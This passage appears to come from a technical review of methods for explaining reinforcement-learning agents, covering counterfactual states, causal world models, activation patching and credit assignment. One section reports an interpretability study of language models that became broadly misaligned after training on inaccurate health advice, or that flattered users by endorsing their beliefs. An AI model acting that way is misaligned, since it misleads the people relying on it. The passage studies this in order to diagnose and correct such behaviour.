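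An encoder compresses each screen into 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, and the encoder learns to prevent this. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the encoder has removed whatever relates to the action, the generator has to get that information from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities should therefore change only the parts of the screen that matter to the choice.

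To find suitable probabilities, Olson and colleagues take the agent's internal representation of the screen and compress it with a further network, which helps the search to stay near representations that the agent really produces. They then look for the point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

where z₀ is the compressed representation of the real screen and π(a′ | z) is the probability of the desired action a′. The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. The generator draws the new screen using the action probabilities at z. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent was moving left and shooting, and the generated screen, in which it would move right, had one enemy fewer.

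Olson and colleagues tested whether these pictures help non-experts in machine learning. They trained one normal Space Invaders agent and one that couldn't see its own ship. The two scored about equally well. After watching a video of each, 17 of 30 participants (57%) correctly picked out the flawed agent. After also seeing ten counterfactual states for each agent, 27 (90%) did. None identified the specific flaw from the videos alone, but 60% did after seeing the counterfactual states.

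Another 30 participants saw real frames instead. For each screen, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for a similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The proportion who picked out the flawed agent went from 63% to 47%, a fall that could be due to chance, and only 17% named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once. The generated frames changed less, although participants in a separate study rated them less realistic, at an average of 4.0 out of 6 against 5.0 for real ones. Changing few things seems to matter more than perfect realism for finding a cause.

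This is a better test than asking people whether they like an explanation, because the agent had a real flaw for participants to find. But this flaw suited the method, since the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's counterfactual states and participants mainly had to notice which object stayed still. The researchers had also used a different generator setting for this agent to make the changes more visible.

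A more serious concern is whether the agent would act differently on the generated screen. The search finds a point in the agent's internal representation where it would, but a separate network draws the screen, and that network's training doesn't directly require the screen to produce the new action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports that this indirect training doesn't seem to be enough to change the agent's decision correctly. Its generator translates screens between classes, one for each action, much as image software turns horses into zebras. The generator's training directly penalises screens that a second network does not assign to the desired action. The paper reports better results on several computational measures, including how often the agent's decision changes. With either method, anyone with access to the agent can check its decision by running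 it on the generated screen.

Generated screens can also be as unrealistic as the smudged ball in Breakout. One that Olson and colleagues generated for a submarine game shows two submarines, although the player only ever has one. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers had by then applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

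### Goals, objectives and chance events

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these methods vary too little. They change only what is on the screen and explain only one action, an approach inherited from image classifiers. An agent acts over time, so its choice may depend on other things, and the authors want explanations to cover five kinds of variable:

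- Features of the situation, such as a pedestrian on the crossing.
- The current goal. A self-driving taxi might take a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger.
- The balance between objectives. A car that fails to slow down might have done so if it had given more weight to safety and less to speed.
- Chance events, such as a blocked road.
- Expectations, meaning the laws and social conventions that the agent has to respect.

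People also want explanations of plans and whole policies. A passenger is more likely to ask why the car took the ring road than why it adjusted its steering by half a degree.

Many agents receive their goal as an input or keep it in memory, so an experimenter can set it by hand, just like the warning light. For the taxi, that means switching the goal from "collect the second passenger" to "deliver the first" while leaving the streets unchanged. An experimenter who changes only the streets could miss the real reason for the detour. If a network receives only the current camera image, that image determines its action probabilities, and a change of goal cannot affect its next action unless it changes the image.

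Objectives are harder to test. If the designers fixed the balance between speed and safety during training, changing it means training another car, which may differ from the first in other ways. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, including one that earned points only for eating power pills and one that earned a point for every step it survived. Comparing them shows how the rewards affect an agent's strategy, but it isn't an experiment on a single agent.

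Some variables can't be changed one at a time. A car 20 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second will arrive in two seconds. If an experimenter doubles its speed, either the arrival time halves or the distance has to double. The result only makes sense if the experimenter reports which of the two stayed fixed.

The rules of the environment impose similar constraints. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, an algorithm looks for a position where a particular move would be best. It finds one that closely resembles the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other, so they conclude that the position is no use to someone who wants advice. This problem matters less when testing what the agent's choice depends on. A position that this game could never have reached is still a fair test if it arises in other games, but one that never arises in any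 game is as doubtful a test as the second submarine.

Some methods are designed to produce counterfactual states that can actually be reached. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model to run the environment backwards and generate an earlier state from which the agent would have chosen the user's preferred action. In its user study, this helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, start from a real state and vary the sequence of actions, so every situation they show can occur. They use this to explain how a learned reward function scores behaviour rather than why an agent chose it.

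### Features inside the network

An experimenter can also intervene on quantities inside the network. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two instructions to a robot, one mentioning the left plate and the other the right plate. The experimenter saves the activations from the "left" run, then repeats the "right" run with one layer's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the output moves towards that of the "left" run, the layer carries information that the choice depends on.

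Each such test requires a separate run, and a large model can have millions of internal features. It takes less compute to estimate all the effects from gradients and then run real tests on the most promising candidates. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) applies this approach to a language model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave in other ways.

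Their features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many directions, or *latents*, of which only a few are active at once. Many latents correspond to a recognisable topic. Their autoencoders typically have about two million. The aim is to estimate how much less likely a given response would become if a latent were at its average level instead of its actual one. If L is the model's loss on the response (higher when the response is less likely), the change is approximately

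ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where d is the latent's direction, g is the gradient of L with respect to the activations, a is the actual activation and ā is the average. For example, if the gradient along d is −0.3 and the activation is 2 above average, resetting the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of responses, each with one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt. For each latent, they averaged the difference in score between the two responses across all pairs, and they kept the 100 latents with the largest average differences. They tested these by *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Another model, GPT-5, graded the results. They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

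Many of the 100 nominated latents steered the models in the expected direction. For comparison, the researchers selected 100 other latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. Fewer of these worked, and their average effect was smaller. The ranking matched the steering results most closely at the top. A single latent, associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", had the highest score in both cases and the strongest effect on each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

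That is good evidence that the score finds causes, but not that it finds most of them. The researchers steered only the latents on their two lists, plus some random ones to show how large an effect to expect from an arbitrary choice, so they could easily have missed a powerful latent that was on neither list. Steering also differs from the change that the score estimates. Adding a latent to an aligned model can show that the latent is able to produce misbehaviour, but subtracting it from the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it was responsible for the misbehaviour there.

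The score can miss a cause because it is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant. Suppose an internal feature adds 6 to a car's braking logit, which would otherwise be 0. The probability of braking is then 0.998, and removing the feature would reduce it to 0.5. But the curve is almost flat at 0.998, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is only 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out this weakness and mention refinements that reduce it.

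Direct comparisons of gradient estimates with activation patching have produced mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of connections inside a language model, and tended to overstate those effects. *RelP* (2025) modifies the gradient calculation and reports consistently strong correlations with patching across eight language models on one standard task. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates closely tracked the patching results in GR00T N1.7, but not in π0.5. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), earlier research does not explain in general when the estimates are reliable. It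 is therefore sensible to check a sample of them by patching when studying an untested model.

### Dependences that a single change can miss

Suppose a car brakes if it detects a pedestrian or if the warning light is on. When both conditions hold, removing the pedestrian alone or switching off the light alone makes no difference, because the other condition is still enough to make the car brake. Changing one variable at a time would therefore suggest that braking depends on neither. The same problem arises in a parliament where any two of three parties form a majority and all three vote the same way.

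Changing several variables together, or starting from other situations, can reveal dependences that changing one variable at a time misses. For example, if the crossing is empty and the light is off, switching the light on makes this car brake. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 two-valued variables have more than a million. Features inside a network can be redundant in the same way. If two features each add 6 to the braking logit, removing either one leaves the probability of braking at 0.998, so even a real intervention on one of them has almost no effect.

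An experimenter can also miss a dependence by measuring the outcome instead of the choice. In another of Déletang and colleagues' grid worlds, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent can pick up a key. One agent collects the reward 96.0% of the time when the door is closed and 99.5% when it is open. It succeeds when the door is closed because it responds by taking the key, which it does 99.8% of the time when the researchers close the door and 51.3% when they open it. A second agent takes the key over 99% of the time in both cases, yet its success rates are almost the same as the first agent's.

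Wulff and Cangelosi's robot experiments may contain a backup of this kind. They edited the instructions in five ways, from substituting a synonym to deleting the text. The synonyms are a control because they change the words but not the task. Both models responded strongly to an empty instruction and to a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right". They responded less strongly when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. Perhaps the camera image is enough to indicate which object to pick up, so the noun matters only when the image leaves a choice. Testing this would require scenes with several equally plausible targets that only the noun distinguishes.

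## Can a causal model of the environment explain an agent's actions?

Changing an agent's inputs can show what its choice depends on, but people who ask why an agent did something often want to know what the action was for. One way to answer is to build a causal model of the agent's environment and trace the action's effects through it to a reward.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used a causal model of the environment to explain the actions of agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learn what to do without learning how their environment works. Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the enemy's base. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a soldier,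 or attack. Nine variables describe its situation.

### Tracing an action to its reward

Madumal and colleagues call their method an *action influence model*. It is a structural causal model in which the equations depend on what the agent does. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others and labels each arrow with an action. For example, the numbers of supply depots (S) and barracks (B) affect the number of allied soldiers (Aₙ), but only when the agent trains a soldier:

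Aₙ = F(S, B) if the action is "train a soldier"

A variable that several actions can influence has a separate equation for each action. The system fits the equations by regression during the agent's training, using stored records of the situation, the action and what happened next. Each record updates only the equations for its action. For example, a record of the agent building a depot updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

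To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. Depots affect the number of soldiers, and soldiers affect how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, which earns it reward. Long chains would overwhelm people, so the explanation keeps only the first and last links.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. The method compares this with a situation in which building barracks would have been the better choice. That situation has 3 depots (S = 3 instead of S = 1) and is otherwise identical, so the explanation is about depots. A template then produces a sentence saying that building a depot is more desirable because it gives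 the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the more useful information that one depot is too few and three would be enough.

This is closer to a counterfactual state than to a counterfactual about how this particular game would have gone with barracks. The paper also doesn't make clear how the method arrives at 3. It calls 3 the optimal value of S, but its formal definition recalculates only variables that come after the barracks in the causal chain, which don't include depots.

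### Predicting what the agent will do next

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks. They ran every equation on the current situation, found the variable whose predicted value differed most from its actual value, and picked the action attached to that equation. This assumes that a good agent will do whatever makes the biggest difference. With the best type of regression for each task, accuracy ranged from 57% for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well, to 95% for StarCraft II. They didn't compare these figures with a simple rule such as always predicting the most common action.

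They then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group received no explanations. Another received explanations from an older method, such as "this action is likely to increase this variable". The other two groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions and received causal explanations. One of these groups got a short version, and the other got a version with more detailed actions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

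| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Short causal | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the first two groups had learned very little. Participants given short causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Participants given detailed causal explanations did not, although their average was nearly as high as the short-explanation group's.

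On five-point scales, participants rated the short causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The difference in how well participants felt they understood was smaller (0.40) and not significant. None of the four measures of trust showed a significant effect. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

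Prediction is a better test than satisfaction because a person's prediction can be checked against the agent's next action. But the clips showed ordinary play, where a person can misunderstand the agent's reasons and still predict its actions correctly, as would usually happen with the car at the crossing.

### A good idea or the agent's reason?

The main objection to these explanations is that the equations describe how actions affect the world, but the agent may not have chosen its action for those effects. Of the two cars at the crossing, one brakes for pedestrians and the other for the light. A causal model of the road would give the same explanation for both, that braking stops the car, which prevents a collision and so avoids a penalty of 100 points. This correctly describes what braking does, but nobody could predict from it that unplugging the light would stop the second car from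 braking.

The method can also make mistakes look sensible. If the light comes on at an empty crossing and the second car brakes, the graph still contains the chain from braking to avoided collisions. The procedure doesn't check whether the action was good before applying the template's phrase "more desirable" to it.

The same researchers raised this objection in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They acknowledged that their earlier explanations give reasons in favour of an action, which may differ from the agent's own reasons for choosing it. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that once ordinary reinforcement learning has finished, no general method can recover the outcome an agent intended, so the information has to be collected during training. For example, an agent that has learned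 only that an action's expected return is 8 has no record of whether the return is always 8 or equally likely to be 6 or 10.

The follow-up paper's solution is to add a model of the policy. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate the agent's choices, with no more leaves than the agent has actions. To explain an action, they find the variables the tree used and keep those that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward.

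They also add a prediction of what the action will make possible. In an earlier study, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour and often mentioned something the agent would do later. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water left by a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft II, barracks enable the agent to train soldiers. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the later action, which the paper calls *distal*. A typical explanation is that the agent trains a soldier because it has fewer than the optimal 18, and that training one will enable it to attack.

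The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations did in all six tasks, although the improvement was sometimes tiny.

| Task | Best equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

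This only partly answers the objection. The tree learns from patterns in the agent's actions, so it can choose the wrong variable when two variables usually occur together. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, a tree that used only the warning light would still match the car's actions 95% of the time.

The filtering step may make this worse. In the paper's example, the tree alone gives the explanation that the agent built a depot because it had 4 soldiers and 1 barracks. The filter removes the barracks because they are not on the causal chain that starts from building a depot. The result is neater, but if the agent was reacting to the number of barracks, it leaves out the reason. A bad habit is likely to involve this kind of variable, one that influences the agent's choice but is unrelated to what the action achieves.

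The researchers tested distal explanations on 90 people, using three scenarios built with the StarCraft II software. Each person saw all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

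(One row of the paper's results gives 50% for causal explanations in the battle, but its statistical tests match 53%.) Distal explanations significantly beat no explanation in every scenario, but they significantly beat causal explanations only in the collaboration. In that scenario, participants chose what they themselves should do next to help the agent, whereas in the other two they predicted what the agent would do. Knowing what an action will enable is obviously useful to a teammate, but it is less clear that it tells anyone why the agent acted.

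### An agent that learns from the same model

The objection is much weaker if the agent uses the causal model to decide. A planner, for example, simulates the results of different actions and picks the action with the best result, so its choice depends partly on the model's equations. If the only reason to build depots is that they allow more soldiers, deleting that link from the model should stop the planner from building them.

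Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, offer a version of this reply. Their system learns the causal graph from data, so nobody has to draw it. It considers each variable in the current situation, along with the action, as a possible cause of each variable at the next step. It draws an arrow if the two are still associated once all the other possible causes are taken into account:

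uᵢ → vⱼ if and only if uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given all the other u's

Neural networks then learn the equations, including how much each arrow matters under each action. To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps and highlights every path from the current situation to the rewards. The same model also generates simulated experience for training the agent, which Yu and colleagues argue makes the explanations "more faithful to the agent's intention".

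In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines (a type of soldier) as possible. The system's explanation for building supply depots is that barracks require at least one depot and that the number of depots limits the number of marines. Both are rules of the game. But the learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, even though workers bring in money. The researchers infer that the agent hadn't tried building workers often enough for the link to show up in the data. A mistake like this can help explain the agent's behavior, because an agent trained on a model without the link has no simulated evidence that more workers would be useful.

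However, this agent is not a planner. Its policy is a neural network that trains on simulated experience and then chooses actions without consulting the model. Such a policy can rely on different links from those in the model. Déletang and colleagues' maze agent, for example, learned to follow the floor instead of the reward pill. A perfect causal model of its training mazes would have an arrow from reaching the pill to the reward and none from the floor. Training inside that model would have given the agent the same experience as the real mazes, and presumably the same habit. Explaining an agent's actions with the model it trained in therefore rules out some errors, such as citing a link that the agent had no chance to learn about, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy relies on the links in the explanation.

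Yu and colleagues tested their method in a small environment designed to contain misleading correlations. It correctly recovered 99.3% of the causal dependencies, compared with 90.0% for a version without the learned graph. Agents trained with the model also earned nearly as much reward as those trained with denser models that are harder to interpret. These results show that the model is accurate and good enough to train on, but not whether it explains the agent's actions. To test whether the agent builds depots for the stated reason, one could inflate the number of depots it observes and see whether it stops building them.

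Their lunar lander example shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. The researchers fitted the model to a policy they had already trained. The data contained too little evidence to show what causes the lander to come to rest, so that variable appeared in none of the explanations. They concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. But a policy that aimed to bring the lander to rest and rarely succeeded would leave the same gap in the data.

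### Simulating other futures

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the actions of IGP2, a driving system that plans as it drives. IGP2 predicts where nearby vehicles are heading, then searches through possible manoeuvres by simulating the outcome of each. The paper's explanation method, CEMA, requires a way to simulate the traffic but no causal graph.

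Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA rewinds to a point before the lane change and simulates 100 alternative futures, drawing the other vehicles' destinations and routes from IGP2's predictions. It smooths the predictions slightly so that unlikely routes also occur. For each future, it records whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and each component of the reward, such as travel time and collisions. It then produces two kinds of explanation:

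- For the purpose of the action, it compares the average of each reward component in futures with the lane change and futures without it.
- For the causes in the surrounding traffic, it trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the lane change from what the other vehicles did, and ranks their behaviours by the weights.

In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front and slows down to turn right. CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes will shorten the journey because the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

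CEMA explains the agent's own decision more directly than an action influence model does, because its simulations vary the traffic and record what the car does. But it still ranks causes by correlations across the simulated futures. A vehicle that is about to turn right also brakes and falls behind, so the classifier divides the credit among three things that usually happen together, though the planner may respond to only one of them.

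The comparison of rewards has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on randomised trials, but in a randomised trial a coin toss would decide whether the car changed lanes. If a car always braked for pedestrians, the futures with braking would be the ones with pedestrians, and no future would contain a collision. The comparison would show only that braking goes with longer journeys, not that it prevents accidents. Also simulating actions that the car would normally reject, as a search through manoeuvres can, would reduce the problem.

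CEMA's top causes agreed with explanations by IGP2's developers in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tested. This is fairly good evidence, because the developers know how the planner works. CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the first scenario to 20, and its ranking of causes was robust to fewer simulations and less accurate predictions.

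They also ran two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant.

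Half of the 200 participants answered questions about trust before reading the explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. Everyone also read human explanations, so this comparison alone can't show that CEMA's explanations caused the increase. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also reported more trust, but people who already liked the car may have given higher ratings.

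The ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. The people who wrote the human explanations had seen only an animation and knew nothing about the planner's calculations, yet their guesses scored almost as well as explanations based on simulating the planner.

### Beating a random explanation

Some experiments avoid human ratings and compare causal explanations with a computed baseline, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from December 2025, includes an experiment of this kind on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. While the agent trains, a neural network f learns to predict the next state from the current state s and action a. The importance of feature i is the average size of the network's gradient:

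Iᵢ = E[ |∂f(s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ]

A feature is important if a small change in it would greatly change the predicted next state. The survey compares the learned importance scores with random ones by measuring how much each varies between similar states. In the pole task, the variance was 0.003 for the learned scores and 0.076 for the random ones. In the landing task, it was 0.023 for the learned scores and 0.074 for the random ones. The survey presents the average reduction of 82% as evidence that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones.

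The survey describes the baseline as giving "uniform importance to all features", but equal scores would have no variance. The baseline's variance of about 0.075 is close to the 0.083 expected from numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it was probably a fresh set of random numbers for each state. Almost any method would be more stable than that. A method that always named the first feature on the list would have zero variance and easily beat the causal model, but it wouldn't explain anything. The comparison also includes no correlational method, so it can't support the claim that causal explanations are better than correlational ones.

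A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't include the policy, which affects the scores only by determining which states and actions are averaged. For any given state and action, the scores would be the same for an agent that balances the pole by watching its angle, one that ignores the angle, and one that pushes the cart at random. The survey reports that the pole's angle came out as the most important feature, in line with physics, and that the network's predictions correlated almost perfectly with what happened (r = 0.997 on average). Neither result tests what the agent was responding to, because both are about how the cart and pole behave.

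A better experiment would use agents whose reasons are already known, and the survey contains a suitable pair. In a separate study of the pole task, the researchers added eight extra features that indicated the best action during training but became pure noise in testing. One agent could use all the features, and its average return in the standard version fell from 416 to 15 when the extra features became noise. The other agent could see only the four physical features, and its return stayed at 500. A faithful attribution method should give the extra features high importance for the first agent and none for the second. Gradients of a model of the cart's physics would probably rank the features much the same way for both agents, because the same physics governs both carts.

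## How can an action's effect be separated from luck?

An action can look good because it helped or because something else went well. A self-driving car that arrives early may have chosen a good route, or it may have met only green lights. The return doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it combines the effect of the route with the effects of chance and of everything the car did later. Reinforcement learning has to separate these effects because training is meant to make helpful actions more likely.

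### Crediting everything that follows

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, makes little attempt to separate them. It estimates the *policy gradient*, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights to increase the expected return:

∇E[G] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(Aₜ | Xₜ) Gₜ ]

Here Xₜ is the situation at step t, Aₜ is the action the agent took, and Gₜ is the return from that point. The *score*, ∇log π(Aₜ | Xₜ), is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Each action therefore gets credit for all the reward that came after it, whether or not it affected that reward. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) describe this as "post hoc ergo propter hoc" (after this, therefore because of this) in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

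The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates are right on average. If luck has nothing to do with the action, good and bad luck follow each action equally often and cancel out over enough episodes. However, the estimate from any one episode can be far off.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The better action adds 1 to the return and the worse one adds 0. Luck then adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The policy has a single weight θ and chooses the better action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the score is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one, and the true gradient is 0.25.

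When the agent takes the better action and has good luck, the return is 11 and the estimated gradient is 0.5 × 11, or 5.5. With bad luck, the same action gives an estimate of −4.5. The worse action gives −5 with good luck and 5 with bad luck. These four estimates average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is about twenty times too large in magnitude and two have the wrong sign.

The standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference value for the return, before crediting the action. Suppose every return in the example were 1,000 higher. The choice between the actions would not change, but the estimates would swing between about +500 and −500. Subtracting 1,000 from every return removes the extra noise.

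Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the estimate, provided that the baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes. On average, a baseline b changes the estimate by b times the average score, and the average score is always zero:

Σₐ π(a | x) ∇log π(a | x) = Σₐ ∇π(a | x) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. In the example, the average score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.

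The usual baseline is the value function V(Xₜ), the expected return from the current situation. The difference Gₜ − V(Xₜ) estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in the same situation. In the example, V is 0.5, and subtracting it barely helps because V predicts the return before the luck is known. The estimated gradient is either 5.25 or −4.75, so it takes about 1,600 episodes for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

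### Working backwards from the outcome

Discounting also reduces noise by giving less weight to later rewards, but it treats closeness in time as a sign of cause and effect. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for less than 0.003% of its value, even if only that action made it possible.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed learning how relevant an action was instead. Their method, HCA, starts from an outcome and asks how likely it is that the agent had taken a particular action earlier. Suppose a car turns left at a junction in half of all episodes, but in 90% of the episodes that end at the beach. The ratio of these figures is 1.8, which means that turning left makes the car 1.8 times as likely as usual to reach the beach. In general, Bayes' rule gives

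h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(reach y | x, a) / P(reach y | x)

where h(a | x, y) is the probability that the agent took action a in situation x, given that it later reached state y.

HCA multiplies each later reward by this ratio minus 1. If the action made no difference to reaching the state where the reward arrived, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out. The advantage of an action is then

A(x, a) = r(x, a) − r̄(x) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ ( h(a | x, Xₖ) / π(a | x) − 1 ) Rₖ ]

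where r(x, a) is the action's expected immediate reward, r̄(x) is the policy's average immediate reward, and the sum covers all later steps. The average runs over episodes in which the agent followed its usual policy, whatever it did first. An episode in which the car turned right can therefore also update the credit for turning left, which REINFORCE does only indirectly, by making right turns more or less likely.

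A classifier estimates the probabilities h. It is trained on recorded episodes to predict which action was taken, given the situation and a later state. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is often easier than learning to predict the future, because there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible states.

A second version of HCA conditions on the total return Z instead of on states. It estimates the advantage as (1 − π/h)Z, where h is the probability of the action given the return. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) points out that this version is biased in many relevant environments. It is biased in the luck example because a return of 11 or −9 is possible only with the better action, and a return of 10 or −10 only with the worse one, so h is always 1 and every estimate is half the REINFORCE one. The average is 0.125 instead of 0.25.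 HCA's theorem rules out this case by assuming that every possible return could have followed every action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three tiny tasks, averaging the results of 100 runs of each. In one task, the first choice determines whether the episode ends in a reward of +1 or −1, with random rewards in between. The version that looks back from states was the most robust to this noise, while the version that looks back from returns did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient. In another task, two actions usually lead to different states, whose noisy rewards overlap. Both versions beat the ordinary policy gradient, but when the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, only the return version still beat it. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews for *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) described the paper as novel but with "only limited empirical support".

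### A baseline that knows the luck

Mesnard and colleagues explain their alternative with a football match. Alice plays with strangers and makes some mistakes, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. Before the match, the best guess was that Megan was average, so an ordinary baseline predicts an even chance of winning. The win then looks like an achievement, and REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes. After the match, Megan's ability is known. A baseline that takes it into account would have predicted the win and given Alice little credit.

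This use of hindsight is legitimate because Alice's play didn't make Megan a good player. The general method, *counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA), extracts some information Φₜ from the whole episode, including what happened after the action, and gives it to the baseline. The main theorem states that if the action Aₜ is independent of Φₜ given the situation Xₜ, then

∇E[G] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(Aₜ | Xₜ) (Gₜ − V(Xₜ, Φₜ)) ]

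so the estimate is unbiased. The mean squared size of the advantage estimate, which is also its variance because its average is zero, is no larger than with the ordinary baseline:

E[ (Gₜ − V(Xₜ, Φₜ))² ] ≤ E[ (Gₜ − V(Xₜ))² ]

The first part has the same proof as for an ordinary baseline. Independence means that learning Φₜ leaves the probability of each action unchanged, so the average score is still zero for every value of Φₜ. The second part holds because V(Xₜ, Φₜ) is the best possible prediction of the return from the situation and Φₜ, and extra information can't make the best prediction worse. (The inequality concerns the advantage. The gradient estimate multiplies the advantage by the score, and for that the paper proves only an upper bound on the extra variance.)

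The table shows what three baselines do to the advantage estimate in the luck example.

| Episode | Return | Baseline knows neither | Baseline knows the luck | Baseline knows the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action, good luck | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Better action, bad luck | −9 | −9.5 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Worse action, good luck | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Worse action, bad luck | −10 | −10.5 | −0.5 | −10 |
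| Variance | | 100.25 | 0.25 | 100 |

The ordinary baseline leaves a variance of 100.25, of which 100 comes from luck and 0.25 from the action. A baseline that accounts for the luck reduces the variance to 0.25. The estimated gradient is then exactly 0.25 in all four episodes, so one episode is enough to find it.

A baseline that takes the action as an input instead predicts 1 after the better action and 0 after the worse one. Subtracting this prediction removes the action's contribution and leaves only the luck. Both actions then have an average advantage of zero, so the learning signal averages zero and the agent never learns which action is better. If the baseline took both the action and the luck as inputs, it would predict every return perfectly and the signal would always be zero. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the algorithm treats every outcome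 as chance.

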